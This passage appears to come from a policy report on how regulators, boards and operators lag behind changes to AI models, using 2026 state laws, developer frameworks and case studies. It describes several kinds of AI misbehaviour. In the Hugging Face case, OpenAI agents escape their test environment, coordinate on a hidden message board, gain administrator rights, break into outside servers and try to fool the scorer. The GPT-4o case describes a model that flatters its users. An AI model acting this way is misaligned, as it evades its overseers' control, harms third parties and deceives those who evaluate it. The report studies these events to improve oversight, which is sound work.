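The state laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a developer can use a new model inside the company without publishing a transparency report. Large developers must instead send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. In California a developer can choose another reasonable schedule and inform the state in writing, but in New York the state's office must agree to it. Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) confirms that the Illinois law as signed also requires regular summaries.

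Internal use of a model can change substantially in the three months between summaries. In about two months, OpenAI gave staff access to its long-running model, paused that access and restored it with new safeguards, so the whole episode could have fallen between two quarterly summaries. OpenAI chose to publish an account of it, but another developer might not, and a regulator reading only the summaries might learn that the safeguards had failed only after they had been replaced.

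Other governance bodies may not learn what a regulator learns. All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests. New York's office may pass them to other government bodies, and from 2028 it will publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. Secrecy is reasonable because a detailed report could help an attacker, but it also means that an evaluator designing a test for the next model won't learn from these reports how the last one failed.

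### The developers' own frameworks

Developers had written their own safety policies before any of these laws, and those policies still determine much of what their boards hear. The policies have different criteria for when a model needs a new assessment.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one fully assessed. "Notably" meant a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, relies more on a schedule, with risk reports every three to six months. A schedule leaves less room for dispute than a judgement about whether a model is "notably" better, but it doesn't depend on how much the models have changed between reports.

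In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 version instead calls for a risk assessment when a new model is first released, and again for later versions that have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. If a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, the company aims to share information with the appropriate governments.

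The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, along with agents for internal use that substantially extend the frontier of capability. It also covers significant changes to how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. Smaller updates are covered if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability, but OpenAI can tell which updates meet this condition only by testing them.

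These policies are also changing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the resulting decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. A review at each stage gives the board a regular occasion to hear about a model before outsiders can use it, but the board learns less about changes made within a stage.

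A developer can also revise its assessment of a model that has changed little or not at all. In August, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability, the highest in its framework. After further tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model did meet it, which means that with the right tools Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September, with extra safeguards. Anyone who relied on the public announcements had the August warning but learned of the firm finding only two days before the release began. Governments may have heard more in private.

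### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical device software in advance. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, so a program that improves whenever someone retrains it could need a new submission for every improvement. In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without another submission.

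The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update, and what results the new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks. For example, the maker of a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans could plan to retrain it on images from new types of scanner, provided it detects at least as many strokes as before in a fixed test. If the retrained program fails the test, the plan doesn't cover it. A program that also looked for tumours would have a new purpose and need a separate review.

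Under a change control plan, the regulator approves the line between routine and substantial updates in advance, whereas under SB 53 the developer decides whether each update is substantial. The regulator therefore knows roughly what the device may become, and a routine update doesn't make its beliefs out of date. The EU code takes a small step towards this by requiring each Model Report to describe, at a high level, how the developer intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. But the AI Office only receives this information, and the developer doesn't need the office's approval for a range of updates.

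The coding company could write such a plan for its agent. Its safety committee might let the engineer switch models whenever the new one fails no more than six of 300 typical tasks, as in the earlier example. She would need the committee's approval for a model that fails more often, and for any new permission, such as access to payment systems. Occasionally a harmless update would fail the test and go to the committee, or a bad one would pass. The committee would also have to require a notice after each switch to know which model the agent was using.

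Such a plan would be hard to write for a frontier model. Unlike a stroke detector, a general-purpose model has no single purpose and no test with known answers, and its developers may not know what a new version can do until they have trained it. Tests are also weakest for the behavior that most worries regulators. A plan could require a new version to show no more misconduct than the old one, but Astra's shorter and less revealing reasoning could have helped it pass such a test whether or not it behaved better. Advance approval seems better suited to small updates of a well-understood product than to a new generation of models.

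### The age of a review

A scheduled review is already somewhat out of date when it appears, and gets older until the next one replaces it. Suppose reviewers examine a developer's models every *T* weeks and take *d* weeks to publish what they found. On the day of publication, the findings are *d* weeks old. Just before the next review comes out, they are *d* + *T* weeks old. Since the age rises steadily between these two values,

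mean age = *d* + *T*/2.

If a review is quarterly (*T* = 13 weeks) and takes four weeks to publish (*d* = 4), its findings are 10.5 weeks old on average and 17 weeks old at worst.

Anthropic released new models on 9 June, 24 July, 1 September and 22 September 2026, an average of one every five weeks. At that pace, a typical reader of such a review would be about two releases behind, though the number varies with the timing. For example, a review with a cut-off date of 10 June would appear on 8 July and remain the latest until 7 October, by which time Anthropic had released three newer models.

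By the same formula, publishing a week sooner reduces the mean age by a week, twice as much as shortening the interval by a week. Quicker publication may also be cheaper, because it doesn't require more reviews. The mean age is much higher when reviews are annual. The Illinois bill, in the version before final passage, requires an independent audit every year from 2028, which the developer must publish within 30 days of receiving it. Even if the auditors wrote up their findings instantly, a published audit could be about 30 weeks old on average, or six releases at Anthropic's pace. That matters less for an audit than for a capability test, because the auditors examine whether the developer complies with its safety framework, and compliance procedures probably change more slowly than models do.

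Readers mostly don't have to wait for the quarterly review to learn about a new model, because each release comes with its own system card. SB 53 requires a transparency report by the day of release and accepts a system card for the purpose. For a model's test results, this calculation should therefore use the time since the system card, which is close to zero on release day.

But a system card covers less than a review of the whole company. It describes a model at release, so a board can't learn from it whether staff have since loosened the monitoring rules or whether several models together create a risk that none creates alone. A model in internal use may not have a card yet. OpenAI itself warns that scores on different cards are often not comparable.

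### Testing a different checkpoint

Even with these deadlines, an outside evaluator needs time to test a model, and the developer may keep training it meanwhile. An evaluator that starts early can report before the release, but its findings may describe an older checkpoint. Waiting for the final version avoids that problem, but the report may then arrive after customers have started using the model.

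The UK's AI Security Institute has published results for two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. In a simulated attack on a company's network, the first checkpoint completed every step in 3 of 10 runs, and a newer one did so in 6 of 10. Both results appeared under the same model name, so a committee that had read only the first would have thought the model succeeded half as often as the newer result suggests. METR's estimate for the same model was also for an early version.

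With so few runs, the difference is weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was better. Two checkpoints that each succeeded 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in ten runs each about a quarter of the time by chance. The institute would need about 40 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of telling a 30% success rate from a 60% one at the usual 5% significance level. Long simulated attacks are expensive to run, so evaluators may often be unable to tell whether a model has changed between checkpoints, let alone by how much.

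Including the checkpoint's exact version label in a report takes almost no effort and at least lets readers check whether the results apply to the model in use. The EU code goes somewhat further by requiring Model Reports to explain how test scores compare across versions of a model. A developer could also rerun a few of the evaluator's tests on the final checkpoint and ask for a fuller retest if the results clearly differ. This would detect a large change but, judging by the Mythos figures, could easily miss a moderate one.

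### Notices that arrive late

Two cases from 2026 show how long it can take for people outside a company to learn of an incident they need to know about. In June, an OpenAI agent entered a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Depending on the exact dates, the company took one to three months to find out and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government.

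Because of mistakes in how Anthropic set up its own safety tests, its models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, at least 13 weeks after the first one in April. It had released two rounds of new models by then. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, also disclosed incidents months after they happened.

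The new laws would probably not have brought these notices forward by much, because reporting deadlines run from the moment a developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe one has occurred. In the Medicare case, a strict 72-hour rule would have brought the notice forward by between one and five weeks. Only better monitoring could have shortened the month or more before OpenAI knew.

The laws' definitions are also narrow. In California, New York and Illinois, a critical safety incident involves death or injury, harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An agent that enters a government website and hurts nobody would probably not qualify, unless it had deceived its developer in that way. The EU code is broader. It counts a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is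 injured, and requires a report within five days of the developer learning that its model was involved. People could still disagree about whether a particular intrusion is "serious".

On 16 September, six days after it informed the Australian government, OpenAI announced a voluntary procedure in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case in which a model acted against its instructions or safety constraints, and senior safety staff decide whether to publish it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including any that may require OpenAI to notify a third party, have no fixed timetable. The Medicare case would presumably have been complex, so the procedure sets no time limit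 for the sort of incident that prompted much of the criticism.

OpenAI published six reports along with the procedure. In one case, from October 2025, a model that couldn't find a source uploaded a file to a public website and then tried to cite it. The report appeared eleven months later. OpenAI says the six reports cover behaviour it had observed in the previous six months, so it may have discovered this case long after it happened.

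It can be reasonable to wait before reporting an incident, because an early notice may be wrong about the cause and publicity can expose a victim before anyone has fixed the weakness. The EU code deals with this by splitting the report into stages. The developer sends an initial report of what it knows and doesn't yet know, adds an update at least every four weeks, and submits a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These reports go to regulators, not the public, which removes much of the risk of publicity. Early reports also let a regulator act before the investigation is complete, for example by asking other developers whether their agents have done the same thing.

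### Duties without a named holder

A deadline works only if somebody is responsible for meeting it. Carlucci and colleagues compared developers' published frameworks and the relevant laws with what a complete control structure would need. The public record is fairly detailed about access controls, monitoring and code review. It is much thinner on who runs the process above them. They found four duties with no named holder:

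- keeping the access policy up to date;
- assessing catastrophic risk and writing the quarterly summaries;
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model;
- reporting incidents.

A regulator is supposed to learn of a change inside the company from two of these, the quarterly summaries and the incident reports. The law assigns both to the developer, but an outsider can't tell who in the company has to notice that a summary is due or that an event counts as an incident. Carlucci and colleagues also found a controller with the authority to expand a model's deployment temporarily before an audit, but found no counterpart with the authority to reduce it.

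They caution that the companies may well have assigned all four duties without announcing it. OpenAI's November account describes who reviews and oversees its release decisions, but it was published too late for their analysis and doesn't specify when the advisory group must be involved. Still, the gap in public information prevents outside checking. If a quarterly summary omits a new internal model, the regulator can't easily tell whether someone judged the model unimportant or nobody reviewed it.

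The EU code requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, managing it, monitoring it and providing assurance that the process works, at levels from the board down to operational teams. The simplest way to comply is to give the monitoring job to an executive who isn't also in charge of research or products. New York requires less. Large developers must name three contacts to answer the state's questions and refile if the details change, but they decide for themselves whether a retrained model is different enough to report.

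Regulators also need staff to read what they receive. When the Commission published the final code in 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that the AI Office's staff were able but too few, and constantly pressed by urgent deadlines. As a result, they wrote, it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier and work out what they meant for the Office. They recommended a dedicated foresight unit and a safety team of 100 people. Without such staff, the regulator could receive a Model Report within five business days and still not update its beliefs about the model.

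## What has happened when one layer knew of a change and another did not?

People inside an organisation, or its customers, can know about a change long before the people who need to know about it. This happened with the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and with three AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. The record of who knew what is fullest for the airliner, because government investigators obtained internal documents about it. Most of the evidence about the AI systems comes from the companies' own accounts.

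### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Its engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In the original design, MCAS acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, needed readings from two kinds of sensor, and could tilt the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds. The new version could tilt the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time and relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. If that sensor stuck at a high reading, MCAS would push the nose down again each time the pilots corrected it.

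The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that flight-test staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the Boeing 737 MAX, knew of a change to MCAS, the aircraft's flight-control software. Key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they had not known about it. Boeing had not sent the agency certification documents that described the change. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, found in 2019 that information about MCAS had reached separate groups in fragments, which made the implications hard to recognise.

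Pilots knew the least about MCAS. In 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave it out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA's training group agreed, believing that MCAS still worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had learned by November 2016 that the system's role had widened and had not told the group, whose final report in July 2017 omitted MCAS. A jury later acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud. Boeing also wrongly assumed that a crew would recognise a false activation and respond within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator, according to the House transportation committee's final report in 2020.

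On 28 October 2018, the sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. With help from an extra pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, the crew switched off the stabiliser's electric motors and landed safely. Indonesian investigators found that the crew's written report left out important details, including the procedure they had used. The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

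Airlines and the FAA then learned more about MCAS in stages. Early in November, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser without naming MCAS, and a few days later Boeing described MCAS to airlines. The FAA's certification engineers told the inspector general that they got their first full picture of the system from a safety assessment Boeing submitted in January 2019. On 10 March an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar sensor failure, killing 157 people. Regulators grounded the fleet within days. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors and act only once per event. The FAA also required pilots to train in a simulator.

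The second crash is hard to explain by lag alone. By then airlines knew about MCAS, and the Ethiopian crew switched off the electric motors, but they were flying too fast to move the stabiliser by hand. In December 2018 the FAA had estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, yet it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Lag probably mattered most in 2016, when certification engineers could have objected to MCAS's dependence on one sensor if they had known about the new version.

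Incentives help explain why Boeing didn't tell them. The company had promised airlines that pilots of earlier 737s would not need simulator training for the MAX, and the House committee found that it had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed that training. Drawing attention to a powerful new flight-control function would have put that promise at risk. A better channel between Boeing and the FAA would have helped little if people at Boeing preferred not to use it.

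### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had changed several parts of the training, including the reward signals, which are the scores that training pushes a model to increase. One new signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, concludes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

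Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically report sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' vague doubts and released the model.

The trial could hardly have detected this fault, although the trial and the tests appeared to confirm each other. In such trials OpenAI measures, among other things, how often users press thumbs-up, which the training had just taught the model to encourage. If people like being flattered, the flattery that makes the model a problem will also help it do well in the trial.

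An invented example illustrates how much weight the testers' doubt deserved. Suppose that 10% of updates have a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. In 100 updates, they would be uneasy about 8 faulty ones and 18 sound ones, so an update that made them uneasy would have a 31% chance of a serious fault. A good trial result should not lower that figure if flattery pleases users as much as a real improvement does. A 31% chance would justify another week of testing, though perhaps not abandoning the update. OpenAI has not published how often its testers' doubts are justified, so outsiders cannot replace these figures with real ones.

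OpenAI learned of the problem from its users. It had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it prominently, but over the weekend people posted many examples of the model's absurd praise. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI agreed that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. In the portrait study by Mohanty and colleagues, individual users could not tell when a model had changed. But ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so only a small share of them had to notice and complain in public.

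The update was in general use for about five days. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could raise safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional over-reliance, but it published no estimate of the harm. The people who approved the release had heard the testers' doubts, so lag was not the main reason for it. They lacked a test that would have quantified those doubts for comparison with the other metrics. OpenAI later said it would treat concerns about behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch even when the metrics look good.

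### Claude's degraded answers in August and September 2025

In the summer of 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had become worse. The weights had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September, traced the problem to three faults in the machines and software that ran the models.

The first fault began on 5 August and at first sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Two more faults began on 25 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English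 questions, and the other sometimes made a model leave out the most likely next word.

Users had the first evidence, but it was poor. Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints of early August from the usual variation in feedback, which is understandable, since people in the portrait study often reported changes that had not happened. As complaints persisted, Anthropic opened an investigation in late August. Its tests had not picked up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the servers, although Anthropic had records of both.

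The first fault was also much easier for some users to notice than for Anthropic to detect by testing. Once Anthropic's system had sent a conversation to the wrong server, it tended to send the follow-up messages there too. Suppose, with invented rates, that Claude fails 20% of tasks on the right server and 40% on the wrong one. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the overall failure rate rises only to 20.16%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level, Anthropic would need almost a million test requests from before the fault began and as many from after. If 16% of requests were affected, it would need about 2,600 from each period. But a user whose requests all went to the wrong server, and who knew the usual failure rate, would need fewer than 40.

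Anthropic reversed the change behind the foreign characters on 2 September and released a fix for the routing fault on 4 September, but the fix did not reach every platform until the middle of the month. It rolled back the third change model by model. Users got worse answers for several weeks, and some suspected Anthropic of lowering quality on purpose to save money, which it denied. Lag explains this case better than the other three. No one involved seems to have had a reason to keep quiet, and Anthropic could have fixed the routing fault weeks earlier if it had known about it.

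### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had believed that this environment isolated the agents from one another and from the internet. But by late May, some agents had begun leaving messages for others on an internal service they all used to install software, and some had found ways to reach the internet.

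The model changed as well. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which reconstructs events from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, reports that OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" experimental model on 11 June. The new model's agents could read the messages that earlier agents had left. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind this model and found that probing of off-limits infrastructure and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had both increased during the run.

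In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI gives this account of what its staff knew.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew or decided | What they missed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of disallowed internet access | That agents would go on to take over the service that carried the messages |
| 27 June | After an alert, responders traced unusual activity to agents in an ExploitGym run and found that they were using a message board. On-call staff advised that the run need not stop | That agents had gained administrator rights the day before |
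| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found the administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline and rebuilt it with tighter settings | Leaders of incident response did not realise that the message board existed or that the agents' communication mattered |
| 7 July | Tests of hacking ability resumed | That the rebuilt service had other weaknesses. Agents were back on the internet the next day |
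| 11–13 July | Nobody knew that agents were breaking into Hugging Face | The whole attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether a break-in it had announced the day before affected OpenAI's data | That its own agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems led investigators to the connection | |

The leaders of incident response learned about the compromise on 5 and 6 July, but they did not know that the agents were communicating, which the responders of 27 June and the team in May had both seen. If a single agent has found a flaw, repairing it may be enough, but agents that communicate can share the next flaw they find. If 1,200 agents each have a 0.5% chance of finding another way out, about six would be expected to find one. With a shared message board, all 1,200 may get out instead of only those six. Leaders who knew about the board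 would have had a stronger reason to keep the tests closed on 7 July.

During the attack, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face confirmed that the agents had also reached five customer datasets, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that on 19 July, agents also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including some belonging to its security monitoring tool.

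OpenAI made the connection partly by luck on 20 July, 55 days after the internal team's first observation and a week after the attack ended. While investigating the alert of 19 July, its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two because its attacker had used them. OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July and told the public the next day. By 23 July it believed it had shut down everything that used the experimental model's family, but on 29 July it found one more checkpoint still running.

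### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

METR also corrected OpenAI's belief about the agents' motive. In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) concluded that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. METR found that they had worked out how to produce acceptable answers within hours of finding one another. They wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and fool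 it. A company that thinks its agents are looking for answers might just hide the answers better, which would not have stopped these agents because they could already produce acceptable ones.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. After their first visit they pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more, including about 1,300 full records of agents' actions and reasoning. Three people could not read all this material, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR says nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also acknowledges that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some drafting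 and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

METR's investigation can't establish who at OpenAI knew what, because the incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation were outside its scope, and METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. The table above therefore relies on OpenAI's own account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objected that the report includes none of its employees' reasoning, which is a serious omission for anyone studying lag. The on-call staff of 27 June may have believed that the environment was still secure, thought that they lacked the authority to stop a run, or wanted to avoid a delay, and each of these would need a different remedy.

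### Lag, containment and incentives at OpenAI

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate because it did not alert the researchers running the test. This criticism is fair for the days of the attack. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI designed that monitoring after it knew what to look for. Responders had also received alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but the tests continued after the first and resumed two days after the second. Another alert would have helped only if it had led to a different decision, which is the purpose of the escalation rules OpenAI has since introduced.

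Weak containment probably explains more of what happened than lag does. The agents all used one service that could reach the internet, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that customers' models run with to measure the models' full ability. ExploitGym also contained tasks that may be impossible. Of its 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If the environment had contained the agents, the leaders' ignorance of the message board would have done little harm. Lag still matters, because OpenAI says it had chosen its controls to suit its understanding of the threat at the time, and that understanding was out of date.

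Some people at OpenAI say that two employees warned executives months before the attack that new models were not being properly monitored during testing. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as fast as possible to meet release dates, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a republished New York Times report. A spokesperson said that OpenAI takes such concerns seriously. If this account is right, the executives had the information and gave it too little weight, and faster reporting would not have changed that.

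California has since sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without enough oversight, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but made only 27 of those incidents public, SGGP reports. If that is true, regulators and outside evaluators who relied on OpenAI's publications knew of about a third of the incidents.

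A dispute over dismissals may affect how much outsiders hear. Early in October, OpenAI fired three safety employees, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. One says he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI says all three had mishandled sensitive information and that it remains committed to outside evaluation, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports. The three warned that their former colleagues had become more cautious. If so, an outside evaluator would learn less from informal conversations and depend more on what the company chooses to send.

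### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who knew first | Which layer lagged | How long the gap lasted | What happened meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing engineers and FAA flight-test staff, 2016 | Governance (FAA certification and training staff) and operators (pilots) | More than two and a half years | Two crashes, 346 deaths, the second after pilots had been told |
| GPT-4o update | Some expert testers, April 2025 | Automated tests, and the managers who relied on them | About three days after release began | About five days of sycophantic answers, harm unmeasured |
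| Claude's quality faults | Users, August 2025 | Automated tests and Anthropic's engineers | Roughly three weeks until Anthropic investigated | Worse answers, to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | An internal team, about 26 May 2026 | Governance (leaders of incident response) | 55 days until OpenAI made the connection | Break-ins at Hugging Face and in OpenAI's own systems |

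In three of the cases, people close to the system noticed something before those with the power to stop it noticed it or took it seriously. At Boeing, information also had to pass down from the designers to the pilots. The last column lists what happened during each gap, some of which would have happened anyway.

These cases became well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often a gap between layers leads to harm. Suppose developers make 1,000 updates in a year. For 900 of them, at least one layer finds out late, and 9 of those go badly. For the other 100, every layer finds out in time, and 1 goes badly. Anyone who studied only the ten failures would find a lagging layer in nine of them and might blame the lag, although the failure rate is 1% either way. A fair estimate would also require counting the updates that went well, including those that some layer found out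 about late or not at all.

Hindsight also makes the warnings, such as the alert of 27 June, look clearer than they were. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff correctly dismissed that month. The on-call staff's decision looks more reasonable if there were hundreds, because stopping the run each time would have made testing nearly impossible, and much worse if there were only a few.

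Cases where a warning arrived in time are harder to find, because companies seldom have a reason to describe accidents that did not happen. OpenAI's pause of its long-running model earlier in 2026 is a rare published example.

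## What keeps the layers up to date, and what does it cost?

Before the imaginary company's engineer changed the settings file on 22 July, she could have asked who else relied on the old agent. Safety engineers call the formal version management of change, under which nobody changes part of a system until someone has checked every control that depends on that part.

A 1992 US Occupational Safety and Health Administration rule requires plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals to review changes to equipment or procedures before making them. A plant must work out how the change affects safety, which instructions need revising and who has to authorise it, and must inform and train the affected workers before it starts up again. The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", such as a new valve that meets the old valve's specification. A new AI model is hardly ever a replacement in kind, even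 if its provider recommends it as a substitute, because no specification describes where the old model made mistakes.

The coding company could list everything that depends on the agent's behaviour (the reviewer's reading habits, the monitor's threshold, the agent's permissions and the committee's approval) and make a person responsible for each item. The engineer could switch models only after all of these people had replied, so people in all three layers would know about the update before it happened. For routine updates, a predetermined change control plan lets the company do some of this work in advance.

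The evidence for management of change comes mostly from accidents that happened without it, so it is suggestive at best. A list can also be incomplete, as when the US Air Force's list of aircraft that needed the older radio mode left out the Black Hawk. The procedure also doesn't cover drift, because nobody proposes it. The company could partly make up for this by scheduling the same check every three months, or after every tenth exception to the permission rules. But if staff had to approve fifty trivial changes a month, they would soon approve them without reading them, so the full procedure is best kept for new models, prompts, tools, permissions and safeguards.

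### Raising the safeguards or narrowing the use

Once the person responsible for the monitor knows about the new agent, she can test the monitor on violations by that agent. Suppose it catches only 60 of 100 violations at the old threshold of 70. At a threshold of 50 it would catch 90, but harmless commands would raise the number of daily alerts from 10 to 40, and the staff have time to review only 10.

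For this situation, Carlucci and colleagues turn the hazard of safeguards that do not match the model into a constraint. Safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed what the deployed model can do and how independently it works. If they no longer do, the organisation must detect the mismatch and then either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model to uses that the current ones can cover. The coding company could therefore pay someone to read 40 alerts a day, buy a better monitor, or keep the threshold at 70 and take away the agent's access to the customer database. Under this rule, it could not leave the agent's access unchanged while it looks for a better monitor.

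Detecting the mismatch is the hardest part. OpenAI had underestimated the experimental model that broke into Hugging Face and so was not monitoring it, the company's chief scientist told Constantin. Because a mismatch can go unnoticed, it is safer to start a new version with narrow permissions and widen them as results come in. That requires someone with the authority to narrow a model's use, and Carlucci and colleagues found no such person named in developers' public frameworks.

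The rule also leaves "match or exceed" undefined, because capabilities and safeguards have no common unit. A company has to turn it into a testable requirement, such as "the monitor must catch at least 90 of 100 violations by the new version". But a monitor that catches exactly 90 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 83% to 94%, and the test covers only the kinds of violation that somebody thought to include.

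### Safety cases with an expiry clause

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It mainly informs governance bodies. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from scores for its attempts at tasks). OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

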